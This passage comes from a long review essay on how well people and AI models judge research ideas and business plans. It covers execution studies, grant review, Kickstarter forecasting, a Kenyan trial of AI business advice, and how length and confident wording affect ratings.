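The second panel read papers that researchers had written, so the AI's prose could no longer influence the scores. The AI ideas' ratings would have fallen this way if persuasive prose had raised them in the first round, or if the first panel had been too hopeful about the methods. Between the two rounds, the text changed, results were added and new reviewers did the scoring, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

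The AI proposals were still longer than the human ones after the rewriting in a common style, which may have helped them a little. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI proposals. When the two systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal 52.8% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the question. Longer proposals may also be more specific, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them.

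Even without persuasive prose, a judge can also go wrong because the text leaves out what the researchers learned. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, describe a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have worked better, but the judge had no way of knowing.

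### Whether early scores picked out the better ideas

On average, the first panel scored the AI ideas too generously, but it could still have ranked them well. If every AI idea had lost exactly 1.88 points, the ranking would have been perfect, and the manager could subtract 1.88 from each AI proposal's score. Si and colleagues checked the ranking by correlating the scores before and after execution within each group.

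| Correlation between scores before and after | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These are estimates of predictive validity, and most are close to zero. The largest in magnitude is negative, meaning that AI ideas the first panel rated more exciting tended to get lower excitement ratings from the second panel. Restricted range probably weakened the correlation for accepted NeurIPS papers, but it is less likely to explain the weak correlations here because nobody selected these ideas for their high scores.

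However, the samples are very small. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value between about −0.25 and 0.54. The −0.32 for excitement could also be chance, since its range, about −0.64 to 0.09, includes zero.

Noisy scores also hide real ability to predict. If judges' errors are independent, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability before} \times \text{reliability after}}$$

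Suppose the first panel's novelty scores had a reliability of 0.415 and the second panel's were perfectly reliable. The correlation between them would then be only 0.64, even if the first panel's underlying judgments predicted the second panel's scores perfectly. A true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.32. Adding reviewers would help if noise is the main problem, but not if the proposals lacked the information needed to rank the ideas.

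The uncorrected correlations matter more for the manager, because she has to decide with the scores she has. On this evidence, picking two AI proposals by their scores might have been little better than picking two at random.

### Whether grant reviewers do better

The human ideas were about as hard to rank as the AI ones, which suggests that proposals in general are hard to judge. Grant review offers a much larger test, because funding agencies score thousands of proposals and researchers can look up what the funded applicants later published.

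Two analyses of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, seem to disagree. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, published in 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that funded grants with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after accounting for the applicants' track records. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data a year later in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the better-scoring grants, because the NIH now rarely funds the others, and found that the scores predicted poorly which of these grants would be more productive.

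Both findings can be true, because reviewers may be able to separate strong proposals from mediocre ones without being able to rank the strong ones. The restricted range in the second analysis would also weaken the relationship, but panels have to make their hardest choices within that range. If the manager's ten proposals include four obviously poor ones, her scores may help her discard them but may be much less useful for choosing two of the remaining six.

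Grant outcomes are a less direct test than the execution study, because a famous laboratory may publish a lot whatever it proposed, and productive scientists often change their plans once they are funded. Proposals may still contain information that reviewers do not use. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of proposals to Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, in which conventional machine learning predicted several measures of project outcomes. The analysis did not include expert scores, so it cannot show whether the software predicted outcomes better than reviewers did.

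### Newer models and automatic execution

All the AI ideas in the execution study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were about prompting. Much stronger models now exist. Software can also carry out some kinds of ideas, which removes most of the cost that limited Si and colleagues to 43 projects.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out AI-generated research ideas. A language model proposes an idea in plain words, and a model then writes ten versions of the code changes needed to test it. The system takes the first version that fits the existing code, runs the experiment and returns a score. The researchers tried the system on improving a small model's accuracy at mathematics and on reducing the time needed to train another small model to a fixed standard.

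When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas, 84% produced a valid result on the mathematics problem and 90% on the training problem. When GPT-5 carried out ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 42% and 78%. An idea can therefore fail because of the model that carries it out, and a manager who saw only the GPT-5 runs might have blamed the ideas.

The researchers then let the models learn from results by giving them successful earlier ideas to vary and combine. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford class working on the same problem. On the other problem, the system cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. These results are for the best of the 500 to 800 ideas tried in each search.

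We also cannot tell from this system whether the ideation-execution gap has closed, because nobody rated its ideas before it ran them. But people have less need to predict which ideas will work when an experiment takes minutes and a number measures success. The manager's proposals take three months each, so she gains much less from this kind of testing unless software can carry out a small version of them.

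A newer comparison, *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), includes both ratings and results. It tested a method that looks for coherent combinations of concepts that existing researchers are unlikely to try, and compared its ideas with ideas from two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated pipeline then carried out some of the research and wrote reports. Human experts gave the new method's ideas the same average rating as those of the strongest competitor, but its reports did better in blind comparisons. Ideas that experts rate equally can therefore lead to reports that differ in quality. The study did not include ideas written by human researchers, so it doesn't show how current models would do in a repeat of the Stanford comparison.

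Better execution may also do little for a weak idea. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated research trailed human research by 0.90 standard deviations in execution quality and by 2.23 in idea quality.

### Choosing experiments as results come in

AI systems look much stronger when they can see the result of one experiment before choosing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal* with eight machine learning problems, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard.

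Models and experts worked under the same conditions. They described each experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent ran every experiment and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. This setup tests how well they choose experiments separately from how well they write code.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

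$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs}}{\text{hours the model needs}}$$

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, averaged 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore more efficient than the best expert on a typical problem, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 0.07.

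Such a large improvement in two years is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 gap still holds, but the improvement is in a different skill. A model in TasteVal can propose something that fails, see the result an hour later and try something else. The ideas in the execution study had to be right from the start, because the researchers were not allowed to change the method. The manager's proposals are more like those ideas, unless she lets her team revise them along the way.

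The problems in TasteVal also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Most business strategies and many research projects have no quick and reliable score.

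In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, models were also worse than experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another 2026 model, rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model submissions that the authors classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined existing methods, so originality did not distinguish people from models on these problems. People may be more original when they choose the problem themselves. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared ideas from automated researchers with those in real papers. In a hand-checked sample of 20, 17 AI ideas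 combined elements of earlier papers where the corresponding human ideas did not.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by giving models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores, and asking what the new one would score. Always guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608, and random variation between repeated runs made it impossible to get below about 0.211. The best models' error was roughly halfway between the two. The models had earlier scores to work from, and each experiment was a small step in an existing project, so predicting how a whole proposal will turn out from its text is probably harder.

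TasteVal supplies the problems, so it does not test whether a model can choose one worth working on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examined this by comparing what groups of AI agents proposed with what communities of researchers went on to study. The agents matched the researchers' ideas at only about 18% of the human level. The low score may reflect poor judgement, but an agent with better ideas than the researchers would also have matched few of theirs.

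## Judging business ideas and strategies

People usually rate AI-written business ideas at least as highly as human ones. No study appears to have collected blind ratings of AI and human business plans and then tracked the commercial results of both, although profits and losses should make these ratings easier to check than ratings of research ideas. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of live ventures and from a trial in which small businesses acted on AI advice.

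### Product ideas and what people say they would buy

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from OpenAI's GPT-4. The task was to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew the student ideas at random from several hundred that an MBA class wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas from the same instructions and another 100 after seeing six ideas that had scored well in earlier classes. Karan Girotra and colleagues published an early version of the comparison in 2023 as *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*.

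The judges were college-age Americans, the people the products were meant for. Each rated about 40 ideas, and each idea received about 20 ratings. The judges chose one of five answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers converted these answers to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% and averaged them. This average, called *purchase intent*, was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples and 49.3% when it was given examples.

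These figures count somebody who "might or might not" buy the product as half a sale, and nobody had to pay, so they do not mean that 40% or 49% of people would buy it. The largest gap, 8.9 points, is about a third of the distance between one answer and the next.

GPT-4's lead was much clearer among the 40 highest-rated ideas, of which it wrote 35. GPT-4's and the students' scores were about equally spread out, so a modest difference in averages put many more of GPT-4's ideas above a high cut-off. A company usually develops only its best few ideas, so it cares more about the top of the list than about the average.

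GPT-4's ideas might have scored higher because they were better described. To test this, Terwiesch and his co-authors had a language model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style and showed both versions to a new panel, in which nobody saw the same idea twice. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.3), so style explains little of the gap of six to nine points. The students had practised pitching, however, so weaker writers might have gained more from rewriting. The descriptions also averaged only 60 to 80 words, which leaves less room for persuasion than a business plan.

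The comparison measured only what people said they would buy. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier research by Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich, which found that purchase intent among target customers was the best indicator of an idea's later value. Purchase intent is therefore a sensible measure, though it may still predict that value only weakly.

### Proposals for the circular economy

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, compared business proposals for the circular economy, which means reusing materials and products. Their 2023 online contest attracted 125 people and yielded 54 human proposals. The researchers produced 180 more by prompting GPT-4, and they call these human-AI proposals because people guided the model. They recruited 300 people online to rate 13 proposals each, which gave each proposal about 17 ratings.

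The evaluators rated people's proposals as more novel but gave the human-AI proposals higher scores for strategic viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality.

The gap in novelty depended on how the researchers used GPT-4. For half of its proposals, they started afresh each time. For the other half, they kept to a single conversation and told it to make each proposal different from those before. A summary of the study, businessdatasolutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026), gives average novelty scores of 3.51 for people, 3.23 for GPT-4 starting afresh and 3.47 for GPT-4 in a single conversation. The single conversation therefore narrowed the gap from 0.28 points to 0.04.

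### Why people came out ahead on novelty

This result is the reverse of the Stanford one, where specialists rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. For product ideas, as in the business result, the human ideas were rated as more novel. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked another panel to rate how novel each product seemed, the students' ideas averaged 40.6%, and GPT-4's two sets averaged 36.7% and 36.1%.

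One possible reason is selection. The Stanford system submitted the ideas that won a tournament, while GPT-4's product ideas went to the judges without a tournament. The single-conversation result also suggests this, since GPT-4's ideas seemed almost as novel as people's once it had to avoid repeating itself.

The judges also had different things to compare the ideas with. The product panel rated novelty "relative to other products you have seen", and most people have seen many products. Research specialists know a smaller body of work, so a combination of two familiar methods may look new to them. Terwiesch and colleagues describe a study that fits this explanation, in which ChatGPT's ideas for sustainable packaging scored higher on novelty than those of human professionals. But a single expert did the scoring, so the result may reflect one person's taste.

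The packaging study also makes it less likely that the age of the models explains the difference. The Stanford system used a newer model than GPT-4, but ChatGPT beat people on novelty in the packaging study without a model newer than GPT-4.

Familiarity does not explain GPT-4's lead on products. If people preferred familiar products, purchase intent should have fallen as novelty rose, but the correlation between the two across the 400 product ideas was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nobody has reported the same check for the circular-economy proposals.

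Boussioux (2024) suggests in *GenAI and Creative Problem Solving* that the higher value scores reflect how developers train and fine-tune language models. That is plausible, because RLHF rewards text that people approve of. The study did not compare proposals from the same model before and after that training, which would be necessary to test the explanation.

Selection and instructions seem most likely to explain the reversal, because changing the instructions changed the novelty score within a single study. The evidence for the other explanations comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways.

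### When competitors have the same idea

A business idea can lose value when other people have it too. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's ideas resembled one another more than the students' ideas did. For example, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser both put a student's reading at a comfortable height. Newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's, and combining ideas from several companies' models increased the variety.

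If many companies ask the same model for ideas, they may end up competing with each other. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 articles, including Cheng and Gao's analysis of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release, particularly in categories where AI could help most with ideas. Other changes in those years may have caused part of the fall.

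### Business plans in front of investors

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested complete plans on people with investing experience. They obtained 309 applications to a European start-up accelerator, which gave each accepted company €30,000, office space and advice. After removing incomplete plans and those not in English, they randomly chose five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected.

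For each AI plan, the researchers gave the entrepreneur's description of the problem to GPT-3.5, an even older model than GPT-4. The model wrote the rest of the plan, which covered the solution, the market and the strategy for reaching customers. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that simple mistakes would not decide the result.

The 250 evaluators had an average of five years' experience investing through venture capital, private equity or groups of private investors. Each read all ten plans, in either the human or the AI version, without being told who had written them. They scored each plan on innovation, execution, investment potential, viability and writing, and said how likely they were to invest.

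The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher overall. Evaluators recommended the human versions for the accelerator 57% of the time and the AI versions five percentage points more often. Their stated likelihood of investing, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 46.7 for the human versions and about 2.6 points higher for the AI ones.

This lead came entirely from the rejected applications, which the AI versions beat by 0.29 standard deviations. The AI versions did no better than the accepted applications. GPT-3.5 could therefore improve on a weak plan but not on a good one, at least according to these evaluators. The 2,500 evaluations give a precise average for these ten businesses, but ten are too few to show whether the result would hold for most others.

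In every case, the entrepreneur had already found the problem, so the AI did not have to. Finding a problem that customers will pay somebody to solve may be the hardest part of starting a business.

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim also checked the evaluators' scores against the accelerator's decisions. Evaluators scored the accepted human plans about 0.6 standard deviations above the rejected ones, so they broadly agreed with the accelerator. In a separate start-up competition with 138 plans, a language model's scores correlated at 0.52 with those of investors. Both results measure agreement between judges and don't show whether the scores predict business success.

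### Forecasting which ventures would raise money

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared forecasts by people and AI models with what happened afterwards. The researchers chose 30 American technology ventures on Kickstarter, where the public pledges money to projects that do not yet have a finished product. The ventures had all launched after developers finished collecting the models' training data, so no model could have learned the results. The people and models made their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while pledging was still open, and the researchers published the forecasts before the results came in.

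GPT-5 summarised each venture's page in about 500 words, leaving out the venture's name, its funding so far and public comments. People and models read the same summaries and predicted which of two ventures would raise more money.

With 30 ventures there are 435 possible pairs. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. That makes 870 comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the ventures by how many comparisons each won.

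All 346 managers had experience evaluating business options. Each compared only three pairs of ventures, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three people with more specialised experience, whom the researchers call investors, each ranked all 30 ventures on paper during a recorded video call. They were MBA students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital, so they were not necessarily the best investors available.

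| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper's introduction reports that the best human judged roughly 60% of pairs correctly, and *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), a university article, gives the same figure. The paper's detailed results give 67%.

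### What a rank correlation of 0.74 means

A *rank correlation* compares two orderings. Here one is the forecaster's list from 1 to 30 and the other is the order of the sums the ventures raised. If *d* is the number of places between a venture's position on the two lists, and there are *n* ventures and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. Gemini's score of 0.74 means it typically ranked a venture about six places from where it finished, compared with about nine for the best investor and twelve for a random list. These figures are the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual rank. For Gemini, the squared differences across the 30 ventures add up to about 1,170, or 39 per venture.

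Gemini put about 344 of the 435 pairs (79%) in the right order, while random guessing would get about 218 right. The rank correlation of 0.74 describes the same forecasts on a different scale. No exact formula converts one figure into the other, because rank correlation penalises large misplacements more heavily.

### How far the models' lead can be trusted

The tournament is good evidence that the best models forecast this outcome better than ordinary managers did. Gemini's lead over the managers' combined ranking would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to show how well investors in general would do.

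Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the best performer in a large group has usually had some luck. However, the 19 models averaged 0.51, above the best human score. The researchers then repeated the test on 26 new ventures, and Gemini scored 0.63, while GPT-5 scored 0.69 when set to reason at length. No people took part in the repeat, so it confirms that the models can forecast but not that they beat people.

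Part of the task was easy because physical products usually raised more than software. The researchers list what each venture was selling and how much it raised. Thirteen were selling physical products and 17 were selling apps, websites or other software. In the 221 pairs with one of each, the physical product raised more in 192, or 87%. Someone who always chose the physical product, and tossed a coin when both ventures were of the same kind, would have got about 69% of all pairs right, slightly better than the best investor.

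A rule chosen after seeing the results can look better than it is, but this one would also have got about 67% of pairs right among the 26 new ventures. Gemini did clearly better than the rule in the first test, so it must have used other information. Knowing which kinds of product attract backers is useful, but it would not help someone choose between ten proposals of the same kind.

The researchers also compared the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks with the money raised by the true top five. The managers' combined picks raised 85% as much as the true top five and the best investor's picks raised 50% as much, although the investor had ranked the ventures better overall. This happened because two ventures, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money. The managers' list included both, but the investor's included only one.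 Any list with both would have raised at least 78% as much as the true top five, while a list missing either could have raised at most 66% as much.

The measure is relevant because an investor who backs a few ventures needs to find exceptions like these. But the difference depends on a single vacuum cleaner, so it is weak evidence that managers choose better than investors.

Combining the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, concluded that AI mainly improved the ideas people produced and that human judgement was still useful for selecting among them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Procter & Gamble experiment measured the quality of ideas by ratings, and combining two finished rankings is different from letting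 a person discuss a choice with a model.

### Why raising money is not the same as succeeding

Kickstarter backers are also judging a pitch, usually before the product exists, so the tournament tested who could predict other people's approval. Backers risk their own money, which makes their decision more serious than ticking "probably would purchase" on a survey. But a venture can raise $400,000 and then deliver late, lose money on every sale or fail to deliver at all.

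The forecasters read a summary of much the same page that the backers read. A persuasive pitch that misled the backers would therefore count as a success in this test, and a forecaster who recognized it as misleading and predicted failure would lose points. Language models may be good at predicting public reactions because they learn from huge amounts of text that people wrote, but that would not make them equally good at predicting profits.

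The ventures also came from people, and GPT-5 rewrote all the descriptions in the same format. So the tournament cannot show whether AI-written plans would do better than human ones, or whether a model would overrate plans written by another model.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde acknowledge several of these limits. They expect forecasting to be harder when competitors react, when success depends on the company's own execution, or when the outcome is years away. A company's five-year strategy for a new market meets all three conditions.

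### Whether business-plan judges can predict profits

In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition with how the entrants were doing three years later. The scores did not correlate with whether a business survived, how many people it employed, or its sales or profits.

The competition gave grants to the winners. If grants help businesses grow, the winners would do better on average even if the judges had chosen at random, so McKenzie and Sansone compared scores with outcomes separately among winners and non-winners. The narrower range of scores within each group may have weakened the correlations. The entrants had also already got as far as submitting a plan, so the result does not rule out that judges can recognise a hopeless applicant.

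Facts about the entrepreneurs predicted success slightly better than the plans' scores did. According to a World Bank blog post about the study, men in their thirties who did well on a Raven test of reasoning with visual patterns were more likely to succeed. The test score alone often predicted success as well as machine learning that used many more facts. But every method predicted poorly, and few organisations would want to choose whom to fund by age and sex.

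The Kickstarter forecasters, who did well, had to predict a decision that other readers would make within weeks. The business-plan judges in Nigeria, who did badly, had to predict three years of trading, during which owners could change their plans, prices could rise and competitors could open next door. A plan contains much less information about those things.

The investors who preferred GPT-3.5's plans were doing much the same task as the Nigerian judges. If scores on human plans are weak predictors of profits, the AI plans' 0.14 standard deviation advantage on the same kind of score is a poor reason to expect higher profits from them.

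### Acting on AI advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured how real businesses performed when their owners could ask an AI for advice. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The businesses included farms, food stalls and internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

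The researchers gave 322 of the owners, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4 that answered each question over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Almost nobody seems to have used the guides, so the trial mostly compares AI advice with no advice.

All the owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and up to four in the two months after it began. After the researchers capped extreme values, the averages for the later surveys were very similar.

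| Average in Kenyan shillings | With AI assistant | With guides |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | 54,832 | 51,392 |
| Monthly profit | 25,987 | 25,699 |
| Weekly revenue | 15,702 | 15,965 |
| Weekly profit | 6,953 | 6,976 |

Otis and his co-authors combined the four measures into one index and adjusted for each business's earlier performance. The assistant's average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial found no clear average benefit, though a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

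The effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. The researchers divided the owners at the median of earlier performance, as they had planned in advance. In the weaker half, access to the assistant lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to −0.03), or about 8% of revenue or profit. In the stronger half, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later published version, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker half.

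The loss in the weaker half is smaller than the gain in the stronger half, but it is better established. After the researchers corrected for testing several effects, the loss was still statistically significant (p = 0.02) and the gain was not (p = 0.09). The difference between the halves was also significant (p = 0.02).

### Choosing which advice to follow

The two groups of owners asked for and received similar advice. Among those who used the assistant, the weaker half sent an average of 18.6 messages and the stronger half 15.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers trained software to guess which half an owner belonged to, and it did no better than random guessing, whether it used the owner's questions or the assistant's answers.

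Each owner had received about two dozen suggestions and had to decide which to try, with no way of knowing which would work. Owners in the weaker half were more likely to cut prices or spend money on advertising. Among those who had only the guides, 39% mentioned such changes, and access to the assistant raised this by about 12 percentage points. Owners in the stronger half more often described changes that suited their own business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café.

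A price cut can easily do harm. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price by 10%, her profit on each item falls from 20 shillings to 10, and she has to sell twice as many to earn what she earned before. A suggestion to cut prices is therefore sensible only if the discount will bring in many more customers, and it can ruin the shop if it doesn't.

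The researchers think poor choices best explain the results. This fits the evidence, but they reached it by exploring the owners' written answers after the trial. The stronger businesses may also have had more cash or better staff to carry out the advice. The surveys ended after about two months, which may be too soon for an advertising campaign to pay for itself.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that some evidence suggests human coaches can make up for a lack of it. If he is right, a company should be especially careful about letting its least experienced managers choose among AI proposals alone. Owners in the trial did not rate the suggestions before acting, however, so the results cannot show whether the ones they thought best were the ones that worked.

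### The missing study

Nobody appears to have blind-rated AI and human business plans and then followed them to their commercial results. The rating studies end before anyone carries out the plans. The Kickstarter ventures had results, but the ideas came from people. The Kenyan owners acted on AI suggestions, but nobody rated those suggestions, and there were no plans from human advisers to compare them with.

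*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the closest experiment, by Ju and Aral, in which participants designed advertisements for a large think tank, each working with either another person or an AI. When the researchers ran the advertisements publicly, people clicked on both kinds at similar rates. However, an advertisement is much simpler than a business plan, and people click on it within seconds of seeing it.

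The accelerator experiment would be a good starting point for the missing study, because each business had a human plan and an AI plan for the same problem. Researchers could collect investors' ratings of both plans, choose one at random for each business, pay somebody to carry it out and compare profits years later. They would have to fund low-rated plans as well as high-rated ones.

Such a study would need many businesses, because profits vary so much for reasons unrelated to the plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly this number of businesses on each side:

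$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

If the AI plans' rating advantage of 0.14 standard deviations carried over fully into profits, detecting it would take 800 businesses with AI plans and 800 with human ones, according to the sample-size formula. At the accelerator's €30,000 each, the grants alone would cost €48 million. A larger difference would take fewer businesses to detect. So would a study of established businesses that adjusted for earlier profits, as Otis and colleagues did, but new ventures have no earlier profits.

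A plan is also hard to separate from the person who carries it out. Entrepreneurs usually know and believe in their own plans, and would probably work less hard on one a researcher assigned them. If human plans did better than AI plans, the entrepreneurs' commitment might be the reason. Assigning every plan to someone who did not write it, as the Stanford researchers did, would make the test fairer but less like the way people start businesses.

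## Separating a plan's content from its persuasiveness

Researchers can separate a plan from its wording more easily than from its author, because they can rewrite the text without changing the plan. The closest experiments to this used short product ideas and answers to quiz questions rather than full proposals. In those experiments, extra words and a confident tone raised people's ratings, although extra words alone had only a small effect.

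### Testing presentation alone

Suppose the manager takes one of her proposals and asks a colleague to write a second version, twice as long, with the same method, experiments and budget. She gives each version to a different group of judges, chosen at random, because anyone who saw both would notice the repetition and probably score them alike. One proposal might happen to suit the longer treatment, so she repeats this with many. The effect of presentation is then the average difference across *n* plans:

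$$\text{effect of presentation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{long}_i - \text{short}_i\right)$$

where $\text{long}_i$ and $\text{short}_i$ are the average scores of plan *i* in its two versions. Differences in quality between plans cancel out, since the formula compares each plan with itself.

It is hard to change how a proposal is written without changing the plan itself. Adding a sentence about how the team will recruit volunteers makes a proposal longer, but it also gives a judge information about whether the experiment can work. Length and content are linked in real proposals too, because writers who have thought more about their method usually have more to write about it.

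### Longer descriptions of the same idea

Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, came close to the ideal test. They made two longer versions of each of 29 product ideas written by students. One repeated the original and added only obvious statements, such as that a plastic storage box would be durable because it was plastic. The other added concrete but unsurprising details, such as a comfortable handle. The longer versions were 1.4 to 2.3 times the length of the originals.

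About 150 people recruited online rated all 29 ideas, and each person saw only one version of each idea. Repetition and obvious statements raised an idea's creativity score by 0.10 points on average, and the extra details raised it by 0.17. Neither changed how likely people said they were to buy the product. Kornish and Jones repeated the comparison between the original and padded versions, and padding again raised creativity scores (by 0.08 points) but not purchase intent.

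The 0.10 effect of padding is small, about 3% of the average creativity score of 3.30 that similar ideas received in another of their experiments. A 3% increase in the human ideas' novelty score in the Stanford study would be about 0.15 points, but the AI ideas led by 0.80, and the AI proposals were only 1.3 times as long as the human ones. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's lead, though the comparison is rough because an extra page in a proposal may affect a specialist differently from an extra sentence in a product description.

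Bigger changes in length had bigger effects. When Kornish and Jones cut a different set of 29 ideas to about 30 characters each, the average creativity score fell from 3.30 to 2.70. A version that short leaves out much of the idea, so the lower score may be fair. Lengthening the same ideas to between 2 and 4.8 times their original length raised the score to 3.47, and this time people were also slightly more willing to buy.

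Kornish and Jones found little evidence that careless reading explains the advantage of longer versions. The advantage was similar whether people took their time or rushed, and whether they rated 10 ideas or 30. The samples may have been too small to reveal a modest difference, but the manager still shouldn't assume that reading more slowly will protect her.

Reading difficulty may also explain why the longer descriptions seemed more creative. People found them slightly harder to read, which made the ideas seem more complex, and they rated complex ideas as more creative. More readable text is therefore not always an advantage. In the same data, it made people more willing to buy a product but did not make the product seem more creative.

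How much presentation matters may therefore depend on what the judge has to score. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that purchase intent barely changed when a model rewrote students' product ideas in GPT-4's style. On this evidence, padding is more likely to mislead a manager who scores proposals for originality than one who considers whether she would pay for them.

### Longer and more confident explanations

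Nobody knew which of these product ideas were good, so Kornish and Jones could not tell whether longer descriptions made people worse judges. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used exam and trivia questions with known answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, answered the questions. People then read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

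In the experiment on presentation, the models presented the same answers in nine ways. They wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and at each level of confidence they gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions, with the answer to each presented in one of these ways.

Participants trusted an answer more when the explanation was long than when it was short, and more when it was short than when there was none. They also trusted it more when the model wrote that it was sure. To find out whether the longer explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called AUC:

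$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in a right answer} > \text{confidence in a wrong answer})$$

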